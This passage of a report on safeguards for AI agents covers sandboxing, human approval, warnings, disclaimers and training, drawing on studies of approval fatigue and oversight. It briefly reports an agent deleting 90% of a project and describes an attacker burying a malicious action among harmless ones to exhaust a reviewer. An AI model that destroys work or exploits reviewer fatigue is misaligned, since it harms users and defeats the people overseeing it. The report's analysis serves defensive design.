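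The print shop would have the same trouble if it enclosed a press so completely that nobody could see a leak. The usual solution is a window or a gas sensor. For an agent, the Frontier Model Forum suggests monitoring the software that connects the model to its tools, since the agent's actions pass through it. This would show that the agent had requested a file or sent an email, but it might not show everything that a program did after the agent started it. A company that needs to see all of that has to put monitoring inside the sandbox and protect that monitoring from the agent as well.

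### Whether software makes these controls cheap

Wayne argues that software suits engineering controls partly because developers can add a limit at little cost, with a few lines of code. That is true of simple limits. The print shop could create a read-only database account or set a daily spending cap in an afternoon. Software controls also cost little to copy. Anthropic published the code for its Claude Code sandbox for anyone to use, whereas every factory has to buy its own machine guards. NIOSH's view that engineering controls cost more at first but less to run seems to fit these cases well.

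The extra computing power needed is also a fairly small drawback. NVIDIA says a virtual machine's overhead is often modest compared with that of running the model. The larger drawback is that isolation makes the agent less useful. When Claude runs code in Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, the code runs on the company's servers in an environment that lasts for one session. This is very safe for the user's computer, but the agent can't reach the user's files or keep a workspace from one session to the next.

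Strong isolation can also make a product less reliable. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. To fix this, the company gave up some isolation. It moved the part that directs the agent outside the machine and left inside only the code that the agent runs. It also moved out some locally installed tools, because they were hard to audit inside the machine and broke when it was updated. Anthropic considers the loss of security from moving the agent minimal.

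These controls also need upkeep. Someone has to revise the allowlist as the work changes, remove permissions that staff no longer need, and rebuild long-running sandboxes before old files and passwords pile up in them. NVIDIA gives the example of rebuilding virtual machines weekly. The guidance in Help Net Security recommends collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before adjusting the rules for detecting abnormal behaviour. The article notes that the riskiest agents are running during that period.

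Engineering controls can be far more disruptive for a leading developer. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and repaired the gap in its network filtering. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August the company had already paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) while it strengthened its safeguards. A few lines of code may be enough to block a release at a busy time, but they can't contain a model that is good at finding flaws in code.

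A deployer should weigh these drawbacks against the time it saves on supervision. An agent in a tight sandbox can work for long periods without asking permission, and Claude Code's sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. A shop owner who spends an hour a day checking an agent's actions could make up the time spent on a day's setup in less than two weeks.

The right amount of isolation also depends on who uses the agent. Anthropic lets programmers approve exceptions to Claude Code's limits because most of them can read the commands. It doesn't expect Cowork's users to be able to do so, and it recommends a boundary without exceptions where the typical user can't judge the request. For programming agents, NVIDIA proposes that some files stay off limits whatever the user says, that ordinary work in the project folder need no approval, and that anything unexpected need approval each time. The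 print shop's staff are closer to Cowork's users than to programmers, so if their agent needs access to another folder, whoever set up the sandbox should decide whether to add it.

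## Administrative controls: human approval, usage rules and supervision

Engineering controls don't cover every decision. A fixed limit can stop the print shop's email agent from deleting files, but it can't be used to judge whether a refund is fair. Employers usually handle such cases with administrative controls: an employee approves the agent's actions, a usage policy sets out what staff may do with AI, or a supervisor watches the agent work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products asked users to approve actions as the agent worked.

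### What approval requires of a person

An approval step depends on human judgment, although it looks like a technical safeguard because software holds the action until someone answers. Wang and colleagues rate its security guarantee as high for this reason, but the software ensures only that someone clicks. To prevent harm, the approver has to notice that a request is unusual, understand what it would do, and refuse it. If the approver fails at any of these, the hold only delays the action.

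Suppose an approver notices 80% of dangerous requests, understands 80% of those, and refuses 90% of the ones they understand. Although each of these hypothetical rates is fairly high, the approver stops only about 58% of dangerous requests (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9). An approval step counts as an administrative control because it depends on a person to do all three.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. The first two match Dobbe's. An overseer lacks the power to change what happens if the stop button doesn't work or the workplace routinely ignores their objections. Control over one's actions includes attention, so oversight fails if watching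 a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

In practice, these conditions mean that the overseer needs time, information, competence, authority and a manageable number of decisions. If the print shop's agent proposes refunds, the employee who approves them needs time to open each order, a request that shows the order and the amount, and enough experience to recognise a fair refund. They must also be able to refuse without the manager complaining about the queue, and receive few enough requests to keep caring about each one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a satisfying job may also make the overseer more likely to want to do it well. A bonus for every refund processed would give the employee a reason to rush the checks.

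### How people answer permission requests

Most of the evidence comes from programming agents, which ask for permission often and record the answers. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes these rates to approval fatigue, in which people give each request less attention as the number of requests grows.

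A high approval rate does not by itself prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97 requests, but so does someone who refuses three at random. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work, so they were evidently willing to refuse some things. They may, however, have rejected plans because they disliked them, not because the plans were dangerous. To tell careful from careless approval, someone has to know which requests were dangerous.

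Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on programming tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, a classifier that can answer requests for the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

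Fatigue can explain only part of this result, since more than four in five people approved the command even early in a session. The testers would also have added very little to the classifier, because they caught just 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. A developer with a live customer database would presumably be more careful. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

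Experienced users seem to replace approval with supervision. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Supervision is a reasonable way to oversee a long task, but it does little about an irreversible action that takes a second. Anthropic adds that the user has to be technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off course.

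Approval can also fail even when people read every request, because a request may not show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from wiped drives to leaked passwords. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative (a few reports fell into both groups). For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

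These reports can't provide a failure rate, because people seldom post about the times when approval worked. Of the reports, 83 described a weakness but no demonstrated harm. Zhong and colleagues also traced causes to the software around the model in 218 reports and to the model itself in 168, so it would be unfair to put most of the blame on users.

Programmers' own accounts suggest that they check some of an agent's permission requests more carefully than others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% checked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64%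 did so when a request was unexpected.

Deadlines can override all of this. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work said, "I'm not going to read anything." The 48% is also self-reported, and it is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what users want, since it may reflect only fatigue or hurry.

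### A model of a tiring reviewer

If attention runs out, asking a person about everything could be less safe than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a mathematical model, not a trial with people. A filter gives each action a risk score and sends the riskier ones to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. After ℓ reviews it is:

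r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

If C is 25, the reviewer catches 70% of dangerous actions at the 40th review and 30% at the 60th. Turan ran the model on 125 sample actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge.

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
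| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety is highest when the reviewer sees only some of the requests, because harmless ones use up attention the reviewer needs for later, dangerous ones. Suppose the print shop's reviewer has a C of 25 and receives 80 requests, of which the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th are dangerous. On average, the reviewer catches 2.2 of the four (1 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.2). If a filter clears 55 of the requests without review, the reviewer stays fresh for the other 25. Even if the filter wrongly clears one dangerous request, the reviewer catches the remaining three. If it wrongly clears two, the reviewer catches only two, slightly fewer than the average without the filter.

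The filter therefore has to be reasonably good at picking out dangerous actions. If it chose requests for review at random, reviewing everything would still be the safest policy in this model, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five.

Turan assumed the decline in attention rather than measuring it, so the peak largely follows from that assumption. Anthropic's testers did get worse as requests accumulated, but they started at about 17%, not 100%. The formula also leaves out rest. The model is a good reason to doubt that more approval is always safer, but it isn't a sound basis for setting the number of requests per day.

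An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose. In the model, if 88% of routine actions go to the reviewer, an attacker who hides a malicious action behind 50 harmless ones succeeds 40% of the time. If only 26% go to the reviewer, the attack fails until the attacker uses about 100 harmless actions. Engineering controls help by reducing the number of decisions the reviewer has to make. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, cut permission requests by 84%.

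### Rules written in advance

Users could avoid some approval requests by setting rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to decide whether to approve each action. For a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

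The people who wrote their own rules blocked about 40% of overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the first group and 54% in the second. After statistical adjustment, their rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than the first group's (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the second group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules, which put off the decision until the assistant was about to act. People then approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the overreaching actions that they covered. A "never" rule that software enforces is an engineering control in the hierarchy, while an "ask" rule is just another approval step. Participants felt equally in control with all three designs.

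Yan added people to the third group after the original random assignment, although the gap was similar without them. A more serious doubt is whether all seven actions were unwanted. Most people in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which strikes me as ordinary helpfulness.

 Nobody's real money or messages were at stake either.

Workplace usage policies are an employer's rules on which AI tools staff may use, what data they may enter and what they must check. The print shop's policy might forbid putting customers' addresses into personal chatbot accounts and require staff to check every quoted price. Such rules cost little and can cover situations that no software limit covers.

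None of these studies measured whether people follow an employer's AI policy. The nearest evidence is how often people switch off an approval step. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission requests or chosen not to be asked again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with requests bypassed. Claude Code offers both options, so using them breaks a rule only if the employer forbids it. Still, many people will evidently bypass a safeguard when it takes only a click. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

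The Norwegian metalworking company got its workers to follow a rule about eye protection, but anyone could see who wasn't wearing goggles. A manager can't see whether an employee read a request before approving it. The shop can check compliance with some of its rules, for instance by comparing a sample of quotes with the price list, and it should expect less from the rules it can't check this way.

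### Green's criticism and the replies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes a broader case against relying on human oversight. Green surveyed 41 policy documents, more than half of them proposed or enacted laws, on algorithms such as those that advise judges whether to release a defendant before trial. According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies require, partly because they rely too much on the algorithm's advice. The policies also create a false sense of security. A government can adopt a faulty algorithm because a human is nominally in charge, and the agency and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong.

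Green would still let governments use algorithms with human oversight, but an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and could not use it until the justification had passed a public review. This is much like treating the hierarchy as a burden of proof.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators in some studies caught automated systems' errors. Better design can also help. In one approach, the system produces a short list that very probably contains the right answer, and a person chooses from it unless it has only one item, in which case the system decides alone. On some tasks, people chose more accurately this way than from all the options. This is a good answer to the view that oversight can never work, but it is a weaker answer to Green, whose main complaint is that governments assume oversight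 works without checking.

Wang and colleagues give other reasons for keeping humans involved. A request such as "fix this bug" doesn't specify what the agent may access or change, and no model can supply a preference that the user never expressed. A model that checks another model may also be misled by the same hidden instructions. They add that, as of April 2026, none of the 21 products relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. That last argument is weaker now, because in August Anthropic made auto mode, which does roughly this, the default on its individual and team plans.

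The argument about missing information is stronger. Auto mode's 17% miss rate for overeager actions comes from 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Only the user knows for certain what a request meant, and someone who asks the agent to "clean up" some code may not mean that it can overwrite the shared history.

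### Turning rules into limits

A rule can move up the hierarchy if ordinary software can check it. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent may read only the project folder, and a program can check this rule instantly and without ambiguity. The print shop could replace "ask before refunding more than $50" with a cap in its payment system, and "check that the price is on the list" with a lookup that fills in the price.

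The software has to control what an action does, not just how the command is worded. Zhong and colleagues describe filters that block the usual command for deleting files but not a line of Python that deletes the same files. A folder permission that forbids deletion blocks both. The limit also has to allow the work users need done. One user turned off a programming tool's delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

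Software can also let the approver make fewer, better-informed decisions. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes in a temporary area. The agent keeps working, and at the end the user sees which files it changed. Only the user can decide whether to keep the changes. In 11 tests with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. The user still has to review the changes attentively, but can do so before they become permanent.

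A person should decide when nobody can write the rule in advance, when the answer depends on something only a person knows, or when a mistake would be severe and permanent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. At the print shop, the owner could decide on refunds above the cap and replies to complaints, and leave routine order updates to the agent, which might mean five decisions a day instead of fifty.

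The shop can then test the approval step by occasionally adding a clearly wrong refund request, with the payment disabled, and counting how many the approver refuses. Ten such requests over a few months would give only a rough figure, but it would be more useful than the approval rate. If the approver misses half of them, the shop should lower the cap on what the agent can refund even with approval, or send the approver fewer requests with more information in each.

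## Warnings and disclaimers: what they change and what they do not

Many chatbots carry a notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Such a notice costs the developer almost nothing and never interrupts anyone's work. But unlike an approval step, which at least holds an action until someone clicks, it doesn't stop anything, so it can protect people only through what they do after reading it.

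### From noticing a warning to acting on it

*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) reviews about two decades of experiments on warnings. It describes a model of how people process a warning in stages: attention, comprehension, beliefs, motivation and behaviour. Someone can accept that chatbots make mistakes without suspecting the answer on the screen, so for notices about AI errors it helps to add a step after belief, in which the reader judges whether the warning is relevant to that answer.

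Suppose the print shop adds a line to every quote its email agent sends, asking customers to check the price against the online list. If 70% of customers notice the line, 90% of those understand it, 80% of those believe it, 60% of those think it applies to their own quote, and 50% of those look up the price, only about 15% of customers check (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5). These rates are invented, but they show where improvement would help. If the shop made the line impossible to miss, 22% of customers would check. If it instead raised the last two rates to 80%, 32% would check.

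Good design can improve most of the steps. Wogalter and colleagues recommend large, bold print and wording that names the hazard, the consequences and the action to take. "Severe lung injury can result" is better than "You could be injured". They also recommend putting the warning close to the hazard in space and time. In one experiment, 98% of people noticed a warning on the filing cabinet they were using. In a simulation of car collisions, drivers responded better to the sound of skidding tyres or a long horn than to other alarm tones. The ChatGPT notice is weak by these standards because it describes the hazard vaguely, mentions no consequences and leaves users to work out which information is important.

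People are also less likely to comply with a warning when complying takes more trouble. McKenna (1988), in *Warning compliance*, gave people a chemistry task with a written warning to wear a mask and gloves, and fewer complied when doing so took more effort. One other person's behaviour could raise or lower compliance, however much effort was needed. *Extending Knowledge of the Effects of Social Influence in Warning Compliance* (2000) found the same effect with larger groups, even when the group was not unanimous. If most people in an office paste chatbot answers straight into their emails, a new colleague will probably do the same, even if there is a notice warning against it.

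Ignoring a warning can be reasonable. Occupational Health & Safety's *Why Warnings Fail* (2004) describes the decision as mental arithmetic in which people subtract the drawbacks of complying from the benefits. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, a wrong answer wastes two hours, and a check takes five minutes and always finds the error. Each check then saves 2.4 minutes on average but takes five. If a link to the source cut the check to one minute, checking would be worthwhile. The calculation changes if the error would hurt someone else, such as a customer or a patient, but the person deciding whether to check may not consider that harm.

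Experience makes a warning easier to ignore. If 2% of answers were wrong, about 55% of users (0.98^30) would find no errors in their first 30 answers. People may also stop responding to a warning because they have seen it so often, which is called habituation. Occupational Health & Safety lists people's ability to adapt among the main reasons even good warnings fail.

### Trials of standing notices

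A standing notice appears with every answer, right or wrong. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the ChatGPT notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. For each of three written cases, students chose between two diagnoses, then read an argument for the other diagnosis, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. Students then changed their answer 15.3% of the time without the notice and 15.9% of the time with it.

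The trial found no clear effect of the notice, but its estimate was imprecise. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59, so the notice could have more than halved or more than doubled the odds that a student changed a diagnosis. The students gave the advice little weight even without the notice, which left little room for a warning to make them more cautious. The researchers had also written each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched was not necessarily making a mistake. The trial is good evidence that the notice has little effect on people who are already sceptical, but weaker evidence about people who trust a chatbot too much.

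Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found that a disclaimer benefited people who were more trusting. They divided 400 people recruited online into four groups of about 100. Participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from a language model and answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem.

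On the logic questions, people who initially disagreed with wrong advice rejected it 44% of the time without the reminder and 56% of the time with it. The reminder group also accepted correct advice slightly more often (71% compared with 66%), although that difference could easily be due to chance. Bo and colleagues combine the two results by dividing the acceptance rate for correct advice by the rate for wrong advice, so a ratio of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often. The reminder raised the ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04) and was the only one of the three interventions tested that improved it significantly.

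The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio for the bean estimates, possibly because people could reread a logic question and find the flaw in the advice, but had no good way to check a bean count. If so, a notice works only where people can check the advice. The positive result is also fairly fragile, since it rests on two questions and one comparison among many. Bo and colleagues warn that the effect may not last, because people learn to ignore repeated warnings. Their participants typically finished in under ten minutes, whereas an office worker may see the same notice for years. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (2021) had already called for long-term studies of how reactions to such warnings change.

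A warning could also backfire by making a system seem honest. Todkar (2026) argues this in *The Transparency Trap*, an exploratory study in which 52 people gave 378 sets of ratings to short texts about finance, medicine and AI. One participant wrote that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence. But the evidence for this effect comes from comments like that one. The position of the disclaimer did not significantly change how much people said it influenced them. People rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 for the most influential version, so the question evidently measured influence poorly. The idea is plausible, but the study doesn't establish that disclaimers create overconfidence.

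Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) are more cautious in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research relevant to chatbots that speak for a company, hospital or other organisation. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. They separate scepticism, checking and reliance, because a person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error. Most of the studies measured only reliance, so it is often unclear at which step a warning failed. Few of them involved a chatbot speaking for an organisation. Blanchard and colleagues add that an organisation may undermine its own disclaimer by advertising the same tool as reliable.

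A weak warning may still be useful when combined with another measure. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with a misleading AI-written article. Telling people beforehand that AI makes errors did not reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. But when a later correction told them what was wrong, the earlier warning made that correction more effective, and together the two eliminated the article's influence.

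### Signals about a particular answer

A standing notice can make people more cautious in general, but it can't show them which answers to doubt. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which ten are wrong. If all 100 carry the notice, an answer with the notice still has a 10% chance of being wrong. Now suppose a signal appears on seven of the wrong answers and nine of the 90 correct ones. An answer with the signal has a 44% chance of being wrong (7 out of 16), and an answer without it has about a 4% chance (3 out of 84). Someone with time to check only 16 answers would find seven errors by checking those with the signal, but only one or two by choosing at random.

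Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested features that can give people this kind of help. Their 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with advice from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

When Theta gave no explanation, links reduced agreement with its wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with its correct answers from 67.2% to 73.4%. Links therefore helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones, which general caution would not do. Explanations without links raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers, so they mostly made Theta more persuasive.

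People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. They agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. One contradictory explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Kim and colleagues did not plant these contradictions, which occurred in only three of the 12 wrong explanations, so other differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. Software could look for contradictions and highlight them, but a developer can't rely on a model to contradict itself whenever it is wrong.

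These improvements leave most of the problem in place. Even with links, people accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers that had no explanation. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click, though those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links were also real and relevant, while a chatbot in ordinary use may cite a page that doesn't support its answer or doesn't exist.

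A signal has to be accurate as well as specific. Bo and colleagues also tested highlighting words to which the model had given a low probability. On the logic questions, people refused more of the wrong advice (62%, up from 44%), but they also seemed to accept less of the correct advice (52%, down from 66%, though this drop was not statistically significant). A word can have a low probability just because a true statement could be phrased in several ways, and a false statement can be made up of high-probability words. Such highlighting may therefore lead people to check the wrong sentences.

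### Labels on deepfake videos

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made video that seems to show a person doing or saying something they never did or said. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested two kinds of warning. In their second experiment, 275 people learned about a fictional local official, and most then watched a video in which he admitted taking a bribe. The general warning was only that deepfakes exist, while the specific warning was that this video had been flagged as a deepfake. The table gives the share of viewers who judged the official guilty and cited the video as a reason.

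| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

In a comparison group that heard noise over the incriminating words, 10.4% judged the official guilty on the basis of the video. Measured from that level, the specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's influence, a large effect for a line of text. However, of the 47 viewers who saw the deepfake with either warning and said it was fake, 21 still used its content to conclude that the official was guilty.

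The figures come from groups of only 34 to 40 people, but Spearing and colleagues found the same general pattern in an experiment with 1,250 people, in which a deepfake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A specific warning clearly reduced ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings were still higher than those from people who had seen no video. Both experiments used invented stories, so some participants may have treated the video as part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

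When the researchers falsely told viewers that the genuine confession was a deepfake, the share who relied on it also fell, from 89.7% to 65.8%. A platform that labels videos incorrectly can discredit good evidence, and someone caught on camera can try to do the same by calling the recording fake. The general warning didn't make people more likely to think that the deepfake was fake, but it lowered their ratings of guilt for both videos. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings because they may encourage distrust of all videos.

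### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some policies require companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo criticised this approach in a February 2026 opinion paper. They doubt that compulsory reminders will do much for people who knowingly choose to talk to a chatbot, according to *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, a news release from Laestadius's university, UW-Milwaukee. In the five-step account, these people notice, understand and believe the reminder, but it gives them no new reason to act differently because they already know what it says.

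They also argue that a reminder could do harm. Someone who turns to a chatbot because they are lonely may feel more alone after reading that nobody is there. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* quotes Campos-Castillo on a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot "in its reality". The case is a reason to word reminders carefully, but it doesn't show that a reminder contributed to the death. The researchers expect reminders to carry less risk in less emotional conversations.

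This argument is about what could happen and doesn't rest on a trial. Reminders may still help someone who has lost track of what they are talking to, and the researchers accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts. Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, reports that the two want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. Until then, a company has little basis for counting reminders as protection for isolated users. The age check is a weak point in Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors, but that measure doesn't depend on how a distressed teenager interprets a reminder.

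### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots now give medical disclaimers less often than they used to. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. For medical images, they report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with their own results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included disclaimers in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. A simple average of the rates for the four 2025 models would be about 10%.

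The starting point for the written questions was a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication. Sharma and colleagues counted only statements about the model's own limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and not advice to see a doctor.

That advice remained very common. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, collected 908 answers from four models in July 2025 and found that 97% indicated the user should consult a professional. The advice was also more urgent when the symptoms were more serious. The main rater was OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the four models, and its agreement with doctors was only moderate for some answers. Even so, by the standards of Wogalter and colleagues, "see a doctor today"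 is a better warning than "I am not a doctor", because it tells the patient what to do.

Other studies have also found frequent disclaimers, though their questions and definitions differed. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which tested newer models on back pain, found them in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about images. So the decline is not universal, but the lower rate for images is worrying if people trust a chatbot's reading of a scan as much as its general advice.

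The trials allow a rough estimate of how much protection was lost through the decline in disclaimers. Suppose a disclaimer works as well as the reminder did on Bo and colleagues' logic questions, where it cut acceptance of wrong advice from 56% to 44%. If the share of answers with a disclaimer falls from 26.3% to 0.97%, about three more of every 100 people who receive wrong advice will follow it (0.253 × 12). For mental health questions, where disclaimers were once much more common, the increase could be nearly ten in 100. If disclaimers have no effect, as in Kıyak and colleagues' main result, there is no increase.

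Logic puzzles are a poor substitute for medical decisions, so these numbers indicate only the likely scale. On the same assumptions, a developer could offset the overall loss by reducing wrong answers by a little over 5%. Sharma and colleagues found that models that interpreted medical images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. They see this as a danger because people may trust an accurate model too much. The concern is fair, but a patient is probably still better off with a more accurate model that omits the disclaimer than with a less accurate one that includes it.

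Disclaimers would be more useful if they appeared mainly on dangerous answers. Across ten fictional eye emergencies, *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1's answers to a case included disclaimers and how often they were potentially harmful. Patients could not have used the disclaimers to tell which answers to distrust. Sharma and colleagues recommend putting a disclaimer on every medical answer and adapting it to the seriousness of the case. The evidence supports adapting disclaimers more than it supports putting one on every answer.

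## What training achieves: evidence from workplaces, phishing and medicine

A disclaimer tells people that an AI system can be wrong. Training is more ambitious, since it tries to give them the skill to notice when it is wrong. If the print shop runs a course on prompt injection for its staff, the course could have four kinds of result:

- Knowledge: staff can explain how an email can carry hidden instructions.
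- Attitude: they think the danger is worth some trouble.
- Behaviour: they look closely at an odd reply before approving it.
- Harm avoided: fewer customer records leak.

Training can improve what employees know without changing what they do, and it can change what they do without preventing harm. An employee can pass a quiz and still approve a reply that leaks records. Another can check every reply and prevent nothing because the records leak by a different route. Quiz scores are much easier to collect than counts of prevented leaks, so it matters which result a study measured.

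### Safety courses at work

Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2012), in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*, found 22 randomised trials published between 1996 and 2007. They sorted the results into the same four categories, with injuries, illnesses and symptoms as the measure of harm. The table gives the effects in trials that compared training with no training, leaving out the weakest. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If results follow a bell curve, a d of 1 means the average trained worker did better than about 84% of untrained ones.

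| Outcome | Trials | Median effect (d) | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 2 | 2.52 | Insufficient: too few trials |
| Attitudes and beliefs | 1 | 0.84 | Insufficient: too few trials |
| Behaviour | 6 | 1.09 | Strong |
| Health | 5 | −0.04 | Insufficient: effects small and inconsistent |

The evidence is called "insufficient" here for two very different reasons. Training seems to improve knowledge a great deal, and the only problem is that there were too few good trials. There were enough trials on health, but they found effects close to zero.

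In one trial with Swedish office workers, training had large effects on behaviour but no clear benefit for health. The workers, or in one group their supervisors, had a session of about an hour on the hazards in their own workplace. Six months later, the effects on behaviour ranged from 0.95 to 2.36, the largest in the table. But all three trained groups reported worse muscle and joint symptoms than the control group, although the differences were not statistically significant.

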